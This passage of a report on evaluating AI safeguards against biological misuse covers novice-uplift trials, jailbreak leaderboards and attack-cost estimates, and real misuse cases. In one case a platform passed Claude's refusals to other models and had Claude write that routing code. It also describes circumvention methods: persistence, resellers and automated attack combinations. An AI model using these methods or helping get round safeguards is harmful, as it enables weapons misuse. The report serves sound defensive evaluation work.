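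The relation depends on how one measures uplift. If a misuser's chance of success is p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, the relative uplift is p₁/p₀ and the absolute gain is p₁ − p₀. With invented figures, an amateur whose chance rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent has a relative uplift of 5 but an absolute gain of 0.4 percentage points. A state programme whose chance rises from 40 to 50 per cent has a relative uplift of 1.25 but an absolute gain of 10 percentage points. Chan and colleagues make the same distinction without numbers. They expect well-resourced actors to receive less relative uplift, but warn that a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when an actor has the specialist staff and advanced equipment to make use of it.

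The number of people who try also matters. If N people attempt a weapon, the model adds N × (p₁ − p₀) successes on average. With the invented figures, a thousand amateurs would produce four extra successes and ten state programmes would produce one, but if there were only a hundred amateurs, the state programmes would produce more. Nobody knows the real values of N, and a single success by a state could do far more damage than one by an amateur. The inverse relation is therefore a reasonable claim about ratios, but a much less reliable guide to where the danger is greatest.

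Even as a claim about ratios, it is probably too simple. Chan and colleagues think people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Amazon's researchers built a similar view into their study. They counted participants as non-experts in biology only if they had completed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology but did not have a life sciences degree. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no skill as well as those with medium or high skill.

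Experts may also have more to gain than the relation implies. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1 per cent. Specialists quoted in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* thought chatbots could be especially dangerous when used by trained scientists.

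### What novices achieved in a laboratory

The best direct evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial in a working laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work without guidance on five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a standard research virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

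The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without chatbots is 6.6 per cent, the trial is compatible with chatbots cutting it to under 2 per cent or raising it to about 17 per cent.

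The interval is wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without chatbots and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only about 36 per cent of the time. The result therefore can't establish that chatbots gave no uplift.

Other measures point to a small benefit. The chatbot group did better on four of the five tasks, although no difference was statistically significant in the full sample. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people in the chatbot group reached the step. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in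 advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The participants' difficulties also help explain why a powerful model may be of limited use to a beginner. The models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for one of the core tasks. People with chatbots submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. On the one task where the researchers could check whether heavier chatbot use helped, people who used the chatbots more did no better.

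The trial is weaker evidence about today's novices. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the newest models it included, became available only in its final weeks, and developers have since released considerably stronger ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case for frontier models, because newer tools make fewer mistakes with sequences and protocols and they expect users to become more skilled. According to a later analysis that Chan and colleagues mention, specialists overstate the barrier of tacit knowledge, and current models can guide a user accurately through demanding laboratory work. On the other hand, the trial's novices had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a lone attacker would first have to obtain.

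The study also doesn't measure how well safeguards work, because the researchers gave participants models without safety classifiers. If anything, it gives a rough upper limit on what a novice could have gained in 2025 by defeating every classifier.

The gains look much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study covered eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models also beat experts limited to the internet on three of the four sets those experts had attempted. Written attack plans fall somewhere between the two results. Before an Amazon model was released, Gupta and colleagues had non-experts draft plans with and without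 it, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model. The researchers confirmed a material uplift for radiological weapons but not for biological ones.

These results suggest two kinds of misuser for testers to consider. Someone who needs help with laboratory work may still fail with an unguarded model, but a person who has a capable laboratory partner and needs help with the analysis could gain a good deal from one. The second person has more resources than the novice most safety policies describe.

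### GovAI's safeguard levels

The research organisation GovAI has proposed a standard that would tie safeguards to particular kinds of attacker. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026) notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, or how they should strengthen as models become more capable. Among its seven recommendations, it asks developers to assess each major form in which they offer a model, since safeguards may differ between platforms or customers. It also says developers should specify how their safeguards will become stronger as uplift increases, even if the model stays within the same capability tier.

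GovAI then sketches how evaluators could combine results from all the defences into "safeguard levels". The defences would include the model's own refusals, as well as access controls and monitoring after release, which current evaluations mostly leave out. A level would be a basis for judging whether the safeguards are adequate against a given threat actor. For example, a public chatbot's safeguards might be strong enough against lone amateurs but too weak against an organised group. Its developer could then reasonably release a model that helps only amateurs, but would have to improve the safeguards before releasing one that also helps groups.

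This framework is more useful than a single pass or fail because it states whom the safeguard is supposed to stop, but it is still preliminary. In a combined score, good monitoring could make up for a weak classifier, even though an attacker may need only one harmful answer that arrives before the monitors react. The levels also depend on what evaluators assume each threat actor can do, and evaluators can easily misjudge amateurs.

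### Biology skill and jailbreaking skill

The main weakness of matching is that skill at biology and skill at jailbreaking are separate. An undergraduate with no laboratory experience may be good at jailbreaking chatbots, or may know someone who is. If a developer assumes people who know little biology are also poor attackers, its test will be too easy for the safeguards to pass.

Getting past the safeguards of many models takes little skill. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, which reported that researchers at the technology company Cisco got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns and obtained information about biological weapons. The result is alarming because five turns take only a few minutes, but its meaning for a real weapons project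 is uncertain. Digital Trends' summary of the investigation describes the answers only as "potentially dangerous" and gives neither the versions tested nor the number of conversations. A novice would also probably need weeks of reliable help, which is far more than a few bad answers.

Constantin's headline also says that attack success rates reached 88 per cent. That figure matches an earlier Cisco study, which Conley and Chang (2026) describe in *Proprietary Problems* as a general comparison of safety testing methods. It therefore shouldn't be read as the success rate for questions about bioweapons. They tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could continue after a refusal. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) gives success rates from 2.2 to 64.9 per cent for single prompts and from 7.9 to 88.3 per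 cent for conversations.

Single-prompt and conversational tests ranked the models differently. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did more than 55 percentage points worse in conversations, whereas Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a fairly high failure rate on single prompts and the lowest of all in conversations, at about 8 per cent. For more than half of the models, the two failure rates differed by at least 15 points. A developer therefore can't infer from single-prompt results how a model will do in the more realistic conversational test. "Real adversaries won't stop at the first refusal," Amy Chang of Cisco told Help Net Security for *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. Persistence takes little skill, so even a test that imitates a lone amateur has to include it.

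Novices may not need to attack a model's safeguards to get dual-use information. In the study that Zhang reports, 89.6 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting such information despite the safeguards. This is one of the few studies to record whether safeguards hindered novices, but it relies on participants' own accounts. Developers also deliberately allow many dual-use questions, so getting an answer easily doesn't always mean that a safeguard failed.

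A misuser who does meet a barrier can pay someone else to get round it. In the clearest example, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave access to AI models to dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developers got round the company's controls, so the scientists did not need to know how. When Claude refused sensitive requests, the platform passed them to a competitor's model. The operator was back within days after Anthropic banned the accounts.

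Automation makes jailbreaking even easier. The developers of that platform had Claude write much of the code that sent biology requests to more permissive models, and told it that they were correcting excessive refusals. Anthropic concludes elsewhere in the same report that the sophistication of a cyberattack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because lone operators with AI tools now run campaigns that recently required skilled teams. Jailbreaking could well develop in the same way.

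Supporters of matching can accept all this by setting the attacker's knowledge of biology separately from their ability to get past safeguards. A simulated amateur would know little biology but have any public jailbreak, a budget for resellers and some attack software. The tester would then measure how far this person got with the answers, since a lack of biology knowledge may still limit them. Hong's novices struggled even without classifiers blocking them. Hong and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer and that the participants may have lacked skill at prompting. Such a test would be more demanding than one with an unaided amateur, and more realistic than one in which a professional attacker also uses professional knowledge to grade the answers.

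### Recorded attempts

Matching works only if developers have some evidence about real misusers. Until recently they published very little of it, and the two main accounts from 2026 describe quite different people.

The first concerns ChatGPT. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's finding that hundreds of users had asked about making biological weapons and poisons since OpenAI upgraded the chatbot in the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step guidance that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Outside experts who reviewed some of the conversations judged parts of them dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not notify the authorities, which it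 was not legally required to do.

These users asked openly, which suggests that many had little skill at concealment and supports testing against amateurs. But the accounts do not show how many meant harm, how many were curious or testing the system, or how many could have acted on what they read. The Decoder also notes that it is still unclear whether chatbots create new risks in such cases or only make existing information easier to find.

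Anthropic's five biology cases involve working scientists. The company found the cases among activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries.

| Work | How the user got access | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant proposal to alter a mosquito-borne virus, with the work planned at a military institute | A platform that evaded regional blocks for dozens of researchers | Blocked the proposal requests; Claude later gave editorial help with related papers |
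| Planning of experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, over several weeks | Rented US servers and an anonymous email account | Confined the work to two weak models |
| Grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system | A reseller serving more than a dozen customers | Allowed it; Claude Opus 5 drafted the application in about an hour |
| Collection and optimisation of animal venom compounds, with state support | An account used from an unsupported region | Mostly allowed it |
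| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Accounts used from an unsupported region | Mostly allowed it |

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. The poxvirus application proposed to weaken a virus, and the venom project explicitly aimed to find new medicines. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that the company does not know whether the research in the first case was meant for a weapon (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, 2026). Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, went well beyond Anthropic's conclusions when he spoke of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers".

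Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, so they aren't a random sample of misuse and can't be used to estimate whether scientists outnumber amateurs. A 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders can't check any of this while the details remain secret, and the findings support the trusted-access programmes that Anthropic recommends.

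Even with these limits, the cases weaken the assumption that skilled people have little use for a chatbot. These researchers had training and, in some cases, probably access to dangerous material, yet they went to considerable trouble to use a US model. The help they received was often modest. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that Claude had mainly given clerical help with data analysis and study design, and it credits its classifiers with keeping the researcher away from stronger models. That is a success for the safeguards, at least in the area they were built to protect.

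In the toxin and venom cases the classifiers let most of the work through, and Anthropic says this was by design. It had built them to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these users were trained researchers working on new compounds. The classifiers could have scored perfectly in a test with simulated novices, and the company would still have learned nothing about these users.

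### When models can help with design

A model that explains published methods mainly helps people who don't yet know them. If it can also help design something new, it becomes useful to people who already know those methods and have the equipment to test its suggestions. Those people are better trained and better funded than the novice in most threat models.

AI has made real but uneven progress in biological design. Chan and colleagues list separate achievements that range from predicting how a protein will behave, to designing one that works, to producing whole genomes. Claude has designed new proteins by itself that worked as intended in laboratory tests, and specialised models have produced working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. But according to Chan and colleagues, no published study has taken an AI-designed human pathogen from design to experimental confirmation. A novel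 sequence alone does not guarantee any of the several further properties that an organism would need to be dangerous to people.

General chatbots can also run the specialised tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent combined with biological software may have capabilities that are not apparent when testers examine either one alone. The combination could make misuse more accessible and more sophisticated. If so, there would be more amateurs to worry about and the model would also be more useful to experts, so a developer couldn't simply replace one simulated attacker with the other.

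Anthropic's own assessments have moved in this direction. Its evaluations found that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. By September 2026, it could no longer say this of its current models. In June, it had already judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors.

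Once a developer makes that concession, matching requires almost the same attacker as the most demanding position. A well-resourced actor can be both determined and adaptive, as the operator of the virologists' platform already was on a small scale. A developer that wants to imitate its likely misusers would have to let testers persist and adapt in the same way. It could no longer justify a weak attacker by saying that the people who gain are unskilled.

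Matching still changes what the testers try to do. The prize contests described earlier asked people to extract answers that the classifiers were meant to block. A state-backed laboratory may prefer to work within the rules, as a legitimate research team might, and collect many permitted answers that together give dangerous help. To imitate such a laboratory, a developer would need working biologists as well as jailbreak specialists, a long project and a plausible institution. The test would also have to cover account checks and monitoring. Anthropic concludes from its cases that a classifier alone cannot separate good from bad purposes in such work, and that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users.

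Amateurs would still need a separate test, since a system that vets institutions carefully might do little to stop a persistent person using someone else's jailbreak. The developer must therefore define several simulated attackers, and definitions already vary. Amazon's non-expert must have passed a college course in the life sciences, Hong's could have no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and OpenAI's needs only a basic technical background. Each choice is defensible, but a developer that sets both the attacker and the passing mark can make its safeguards look better without improving them. Outsiders would also struggle to compare its results with those of other developers.

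## The case for fixed, shared tests as a minimum standard

In a fixed test, every company's system faces the same attacks. The main attraction is that if an outside body chooses the attacks and the passing mark, a developer can't adjust either to suit its own model. The results of adaptive tests depend on who attacks, for how long and with what inside knowledge. A developer whose testers failed for 1,700 hours may have better safeguards than a rival whose testers succeeded in 40, or it may have had worse testers. Nobody can repeat an adaptive test exactly either, because the testers have learned from it and the developer has usually fixed what they found.

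Developers publish little that would help an outsider compare their safeguards. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), they usually compare a new model with their own previous one, which can show that the safeguards have improved but not whether they are good enough or better than a competitor's.

The comparison matters because an attacker refused by one chatbot can try another, as the virologists' platform did when it passed refused requests to a competitor's model. If switching is easy, modest safeguards at every company may protect the public better than excellent safeguards at one. A cheap test that finds the models with the worst safeguards would then be valuable even if it couldn't identify those with the best.

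### How FAR.AI built its leaderboard

The fullest example is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) from FAR.AI, the non-profit that had earlier spent 40 hours attacking ChatGPT agent. The team tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through their developers' paid APIs. They also tested three older models for comparison.

The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. It wrote its own versions because companies tend to block prompts that have circulated widely. Software then combined the techniques into complete attacks. There were more than 100 million valid combinations, so the team ran 1,000 chosen at random. It also ran 500 that one experienced red-teamer composed based on what had worked in the past, without tailoring them to any particular model.

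Each attack had to extract answers to harmful requests, which the researchers call attacker goals. There were 360 goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technically specific requests with little or no legitimate use, and two outside specialists rated each one. The other half were less technical but openly harmful. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the goals in at least one domain.

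Running every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so the team tested in three stages. It first tried each attack on eight goals per domain. It tried attacks that worked on at least half of those on 24 different goals, and those that again worked on at least half on all 72. Automated graders checked whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful content the researchers sought.

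Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, which they call dynamic, citing cost. Running an attack that searches for a weakness is affordable for a handful of goals, but running hundreds of such attacks on hundreds of goals is not. Some of the attacks they did use included follow-up messages, but the team wrote these in advance. They acknowledge that dynamic attacks can be especially effective against the strongest systems, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The leaderboard therefore omits the attacks that would reveal the most about its highest-ranked models.

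### Two models failed and two did not

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200, if one exists |

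Expert guidance raised the share of attacks that were universal from 6.3 to 77 per cent on Grok 4.5 and from 1.8 to 46 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two weaker models. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in several domains. Neither method produced a universal jailbreak on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the older models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The researchers also put each request to the models ten times without any jailbreak, to imitate someone who keeps repeating a question. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once on 15 of the 360 goals, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on one goal each, and Claude Fable 5 on none. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol would have looked equally safe if the test had stopped there. The fixed attacks showed a clear difference between them, which is good evidence that a test can be useful without being adaptive.

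### The biology results

In biology the four models were much closer together. Random search found no universal biological jailbreak in any of them. With expert guidance, the researchers found ten in Grok 4.3 but none in its successor, Grok 4.5, which had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains. The gap announced in FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), combines all five domains, so it is not evidence that Grok 4.5 has weaker biological safeguards than Claude Fable 5.

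Developers appear to have concentrated their defences on biology. When the researchers asked for help without a jailbreak, Gemini 3.1 Pro's filters blocked at least 97 per cent of biological requests before the model could answer, but less than 3 per cent of requests in every other domain. For Grok 4.5, the figure was over 80 per cent in biology and at most 39 per cent elsewhere. An overall score can therefore be a poor guide to how well a company protects against misuse in the domain where a failure might be worst.

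The biology results are also the least certain, because the automated graders often missed successful attacks. When the researchers compared the graders' verdicts with human judgements on 600 responses, they found that the graders had missed 20 of the 60 successful biology jailbreaks, or 33 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 23 to 46), compared with 11 per cent in cyber. If the graders missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 biological goals would appear to work on only 67 per cent, short of the 75 per cent mark. The errors can't have been spread that evenly, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did reach the mark, but some universal biological jailbreaks may have gone uncounted. Timm and colleagues argue that grading errors don't alter the comparison between models. This is convincing when one model has hundreds of universal jailbreaks and another has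 none, but much less so in biology, where a few missed jailbreaks would change the result.

### What zero successes prove

A test without a single success still limits how common successful attacks can be. Suppose that each randomly composed attack has a probability p of being universal. As before, the chance that n such attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest value of p that is still plausible, one sets this chance to 5 per cent:

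(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 random attacks with no success, one can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 0.3 per cent of possible combinations are universal jailbreaks.

A limit of 0.3 per cent still allows for up to 300,000 successful combinations out of 100 million, and an attacker needs only one. Running 10,000 random attacks without a success would lower the limit to 0.03 per cent, or 30,000 combinations. The calculation also assumes that the graders recognise every universal jailbreak, which is doubtful in biology.

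The 500 expert-guided attacks don't fit this calculation, because the rule requires a random sample and the expert chose attacks that looked promising. The failure of all 500 against the other two models is still stronger evidence than the failure of 500 more random attacks would have been, because an expert's attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok 4.5 and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

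A bigger limitation is that the rule applies only to the 67 techniques as FAR.AI's software combines them. A new technique, or an attack that learns from each refusal, could succeed every time without changing the 0.3 per cent figure. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also let through very few fixed attacks.

### What the dollar figures measure

The costs of $58 and $278 are averages. The researchers divided what they spent on random attacks against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. In total, they spent only about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas Anthropic's first bounty paid out $95,000 in prizes.

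A real attacker would need only one jailbreak but would want to know that it was reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for someone who tries each candidate attack on eight requests, discards it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise continues to 103 requests to confirm that it is universal. The expected cost is

c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R

Here c is the average price of one request and s is the average chance that a candidate passes the first check. N is the number of candidates, and W is the number of them expected to pass both checks, so the attacker must try N/W candidates on average to find one that works. R, which is at least 1, corrects for candidates that are minor variations of the same idea.

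For Grok 4.5 this estimate ranges from $102 to $206 in the four domains where random search succeeded, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro from $307 to $581. An attacker who skipped the first check would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The cost depends heavily on the attacker's method, but Gemini cost more to break than Grok in every setting the researchers tried.

When no attack has succeeded, W is zero and the formula gives no answer. Timm and colleagues then use the rule of three to set W to about 3, which gives the lower bound of $14,200. This bound depends on how many attacks they ran, so it does not measure the price of breaking Claude Fable 5. They report the same bound for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, and readers can't use it to tell which of the four models has the best biological safeguards.

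All the estimates count only the fees for using the model. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they exclude the attacker's time and the cost of replacing banned accounts. They are therefore too low for most amateurs, but may be too high for an expert, who wouldn't choose attacks at random. The researchers recommend using the figures to compare models, not as absolute prices.

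### Whether a weak test predicts a strong one

A fixed test would be more valuable if the models that did best on it also did best against stronger attackers. FAR.AI's data provide some evidence that they do. Timm and colleagues compared the average success rates of random and expert-guided attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in each of the five domains. The rank correlation across these ten model-domain pairs was 0.93, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the pairs identically. The researchers conclude that the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as random search, but more effectively.

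The calculation excludes Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because neither failed often enough to produce the variation a correlation requires. It therefore can't show which of the two is stronger, or whether either would withstand an adaptive attacker. The sample is also small. Ten independent pairs would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 0.98, and these pairs are not fully independent, since each model contributes five. Some agreement was also to be expected because both methods used the same 67 techniques.

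Results agreed less when the kind of attack changed. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had people attack several defences over a conversation. The human attackers succeeded on more than 70 per cent of harmful requests, while automated attacks using a single message had reported success rates below 10 per cent against the same defences. They also recovered dual-use biosecurity knowledge from models that had undergone "unlearning", a form of training meant to remove it.

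In Cisco's general safety tests, using conversations instead of single prompts changed the models' ranking, as described earlier, and also revealed differences between some models that had scored similarly. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude models all had failure rates in the low single digits on single prompts. In conversations, the Claude models failed between 11 and 16 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 failed nearly 25 per cent of the time.

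A model's settings can matter as much as the attack. In Cisco's conversations, Grok 4.1 Fast failed 88 per cent of the time with its reasoning mode off, and turning reasoning on cut the rate by more than 40 percentage points. FAR.AI ran most of its models at or near their highest reasoning level, where they are usually hardest to jailbreak. That tests the models under similar conditions, but a real attacker could choose a weaker setting.

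A fixed test can roughly rank the systems that fail it, but it can't certify the ones that pass. A failure is much more informative than a pass, because a system that fails against known attacks combined at random will also fail against an expert who can use those attacks and others.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI uses this asymmetry in its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it published with the leaderboard. Under version 1.0, developers should use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack of the kinds tested can reliably extract practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues write that a model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but one that fails it certainly lacks state-of-the-art security.

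The minimum standard can be set without deciding how much security is enough, which would require a view of every likely attacker. It requires only that each company match defences that several competitors have already described publicly and put into use. A developer can hardly argue that this is technically impossible, although it might object to the cost or to the number of harmless requests that stronger filters would block. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use the results to decide which models and domains deserve more expensive testing. The second use suits the evidence better, because officials may take a pass on a procurement form as certifying that a system is safe.

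The standard also treats all universal jailbreaks alike, however useful their answers are to the attacker. FAR.AI's graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, not whether it was correct. Cunningham and colleagues had found that two jailbreaks made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate, so some of the jailbreaks on the leaderboard may be less useful than they appear. Timm and colleagues reply that, according to newer research, this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable.

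The Frontier Model Forum is working on a way to grade such differences. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scale that scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four measures: how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak applies, how easy it is to deploy, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak scores zero for capability if it offers nothing beyond what other tools provide. The draft covers only cyberattacks, and the Forum advised against relying on it during the comment period, which ran until 21 December 2026. A biological version would make reports from different developers easier to compare, but the raters would first have to agree on how to measure uplift.

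### BioTIER and published refusal rates

A model could easily pass a test that counted only harmful answers by refusing everything, so some fixed tests also measure whether models remain helpful. Scale AI's *Fortress* contains over 1,010 adversarial prompts on subjects including biological weapons, each paired with a harmless counterpart.

BioTIER, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is the most detailed test of this kind for biology. As SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* explains, 15 specialists with PhD-level expertise wrote its 542 prompts, which fall into three groups. A model should refuse the 249 most dangerous requests no matter who asks. Another 149 concern dual-use research, and a model should refuse them from the general public but could answer them for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some resemble dangerous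 requests, and a model should always answer them.

SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers. In the two groups of requests that models shouldn't answer for the public, the least cautious model refused under 10 per cent and the most cautious refused almost all. Every open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) refused fewer than half. Almost every model answered nearly all the harmless questions, and none answered fewer than 75 per cent. The strictest models refused more harmless questions than the others, but mainly ones close to dangerous subjects.

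Because the prompts stayed the same, SecureBio could also see when a company changed its safeguards. Over three months, refusals of dangerous requests by Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30 per cent after Google added a filter in front of the model, with no loss on the harmless questions. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused less than before, and Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed. If the testers had invented new attacks each time, they would have found it hard to tell whether different results came from the models or the attacks.

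A fixed test can also reveal a weak layer that the others hide. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model with its biological classifiers switched off. One benchmark consisted of requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of these requests without classifiers, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 per cent. With all production safeguards on, it refused every request, so a test of the finished product would have missed the problem. SecureBio told OpenAI, and before the public release on 17 November 2026 OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without classifiers. A model and its external filters can also contribute unequally to a single refusal score. In one result from LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a filter blocked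 40 per cent of tasks before the model could respond, and the model refused another 20 per cent.

BioTIER doesn't yet include jailbreaks, although SecureBio plans to add them. A high score shows that a model recognises dangerous requests made openly, which is much easier than resisting someone trying to deceive it.

Refusal rates that developers publish for their own models have the same weakness, and often come with less detail about the method. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (Richter, 2026) reports that Meta claimed its Muse Spark model refused 98 per cent of bioweapons requests. Readers can't tell from that number alone how difficult the requests were or whether anyone tried to get round a refusal. OpenAI's two figures for ChatGPT agent, from different sets of prompts, were nine percentage points apart, so the choice of prompts alone can change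 the rate considerably.

Even a perfectly measured 98 per cent could describe very different safeguards. If the model failed at random, a user who kept trying would soon get a harmful answer. If it always failed on the same 2 per cent of questions, repeating the others would not help, but anyone who asked one of the unprotected questions would get an answer at once. In Richter's own small test, Muse Spark missed hints of harmful intent in several of 11 otherwise harmless questions. This is weak evidence about bioweapons, but it suggests that the model could overlook a purpose the user had not stated openly.

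### Keeping a fixed test useful

Once developers know the attacks in a fixed test, they can block those attacks without making the model safer against others. FAR.AI withheld details from the public but gave the companies an unredacted report so that they could fix the weaknesses. That was the responsible choice, but a better score on the same attacks would now be weaker evidence of improved safeguards. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change and to add new models as they appear. The models it tested in July already have successors, so its results describe the companies' defences at that time.

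Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, covers newer models. Gray Swan collects attacks through public contests and keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in a model's training data. Its biological test has covered 54 models and scores each by the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 2.9 per cent, GPT-6.2 Sol 3.3 per cent and Gemini 4 Neon 6.2 per cent. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but a universal jailbreak has to work on three quarters of requests, which is far harder to achieve than one successful attempt. The newer scores therefore don't mean that OpenAI's safeguards have become worse.

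A single-attempt score also understates what a persistent attacker could achieve. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tests.

Private test items make cheating harder, but outsiders must then trust whoever runs the test. Gray Swan (2026) says it funds its public evaluations itself, controls what it publishes and has a conflict-of-interest policy. It also runs private evaluations for AI developers, and it created 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models appear in the results. The prompt injection results show no sign of favouritism, since Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, but a test that governments relied on would need stronger guarantees than a company's own policy.

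FAR.AI, SecureBio and Gray Swan all score a model's answers, not whether its developer notices the person asking. A company could therefore get a perfect mark while ignoring thousands of failed attacks from one account, or a mediocre mark even though it would have banned the attacker within an hour.

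## The case for relying on monitoring, response and controls outside the model

Skilled attackers have beaten most of the safeguards they had enough time to study, including a version of Anthropic's classifiers that had survived its bounty. The last of the four positions is that developers should plan for this. A test before release can estimate how long a defence will hold, but on this view developers shouldn't base the release decision on it, because the defence will probably fail eventually. They should rely instead on catching misuse early, closing each jailbreak quickly, and blocking the steps that follow a harmful answer, such as buying synthetic DNA.

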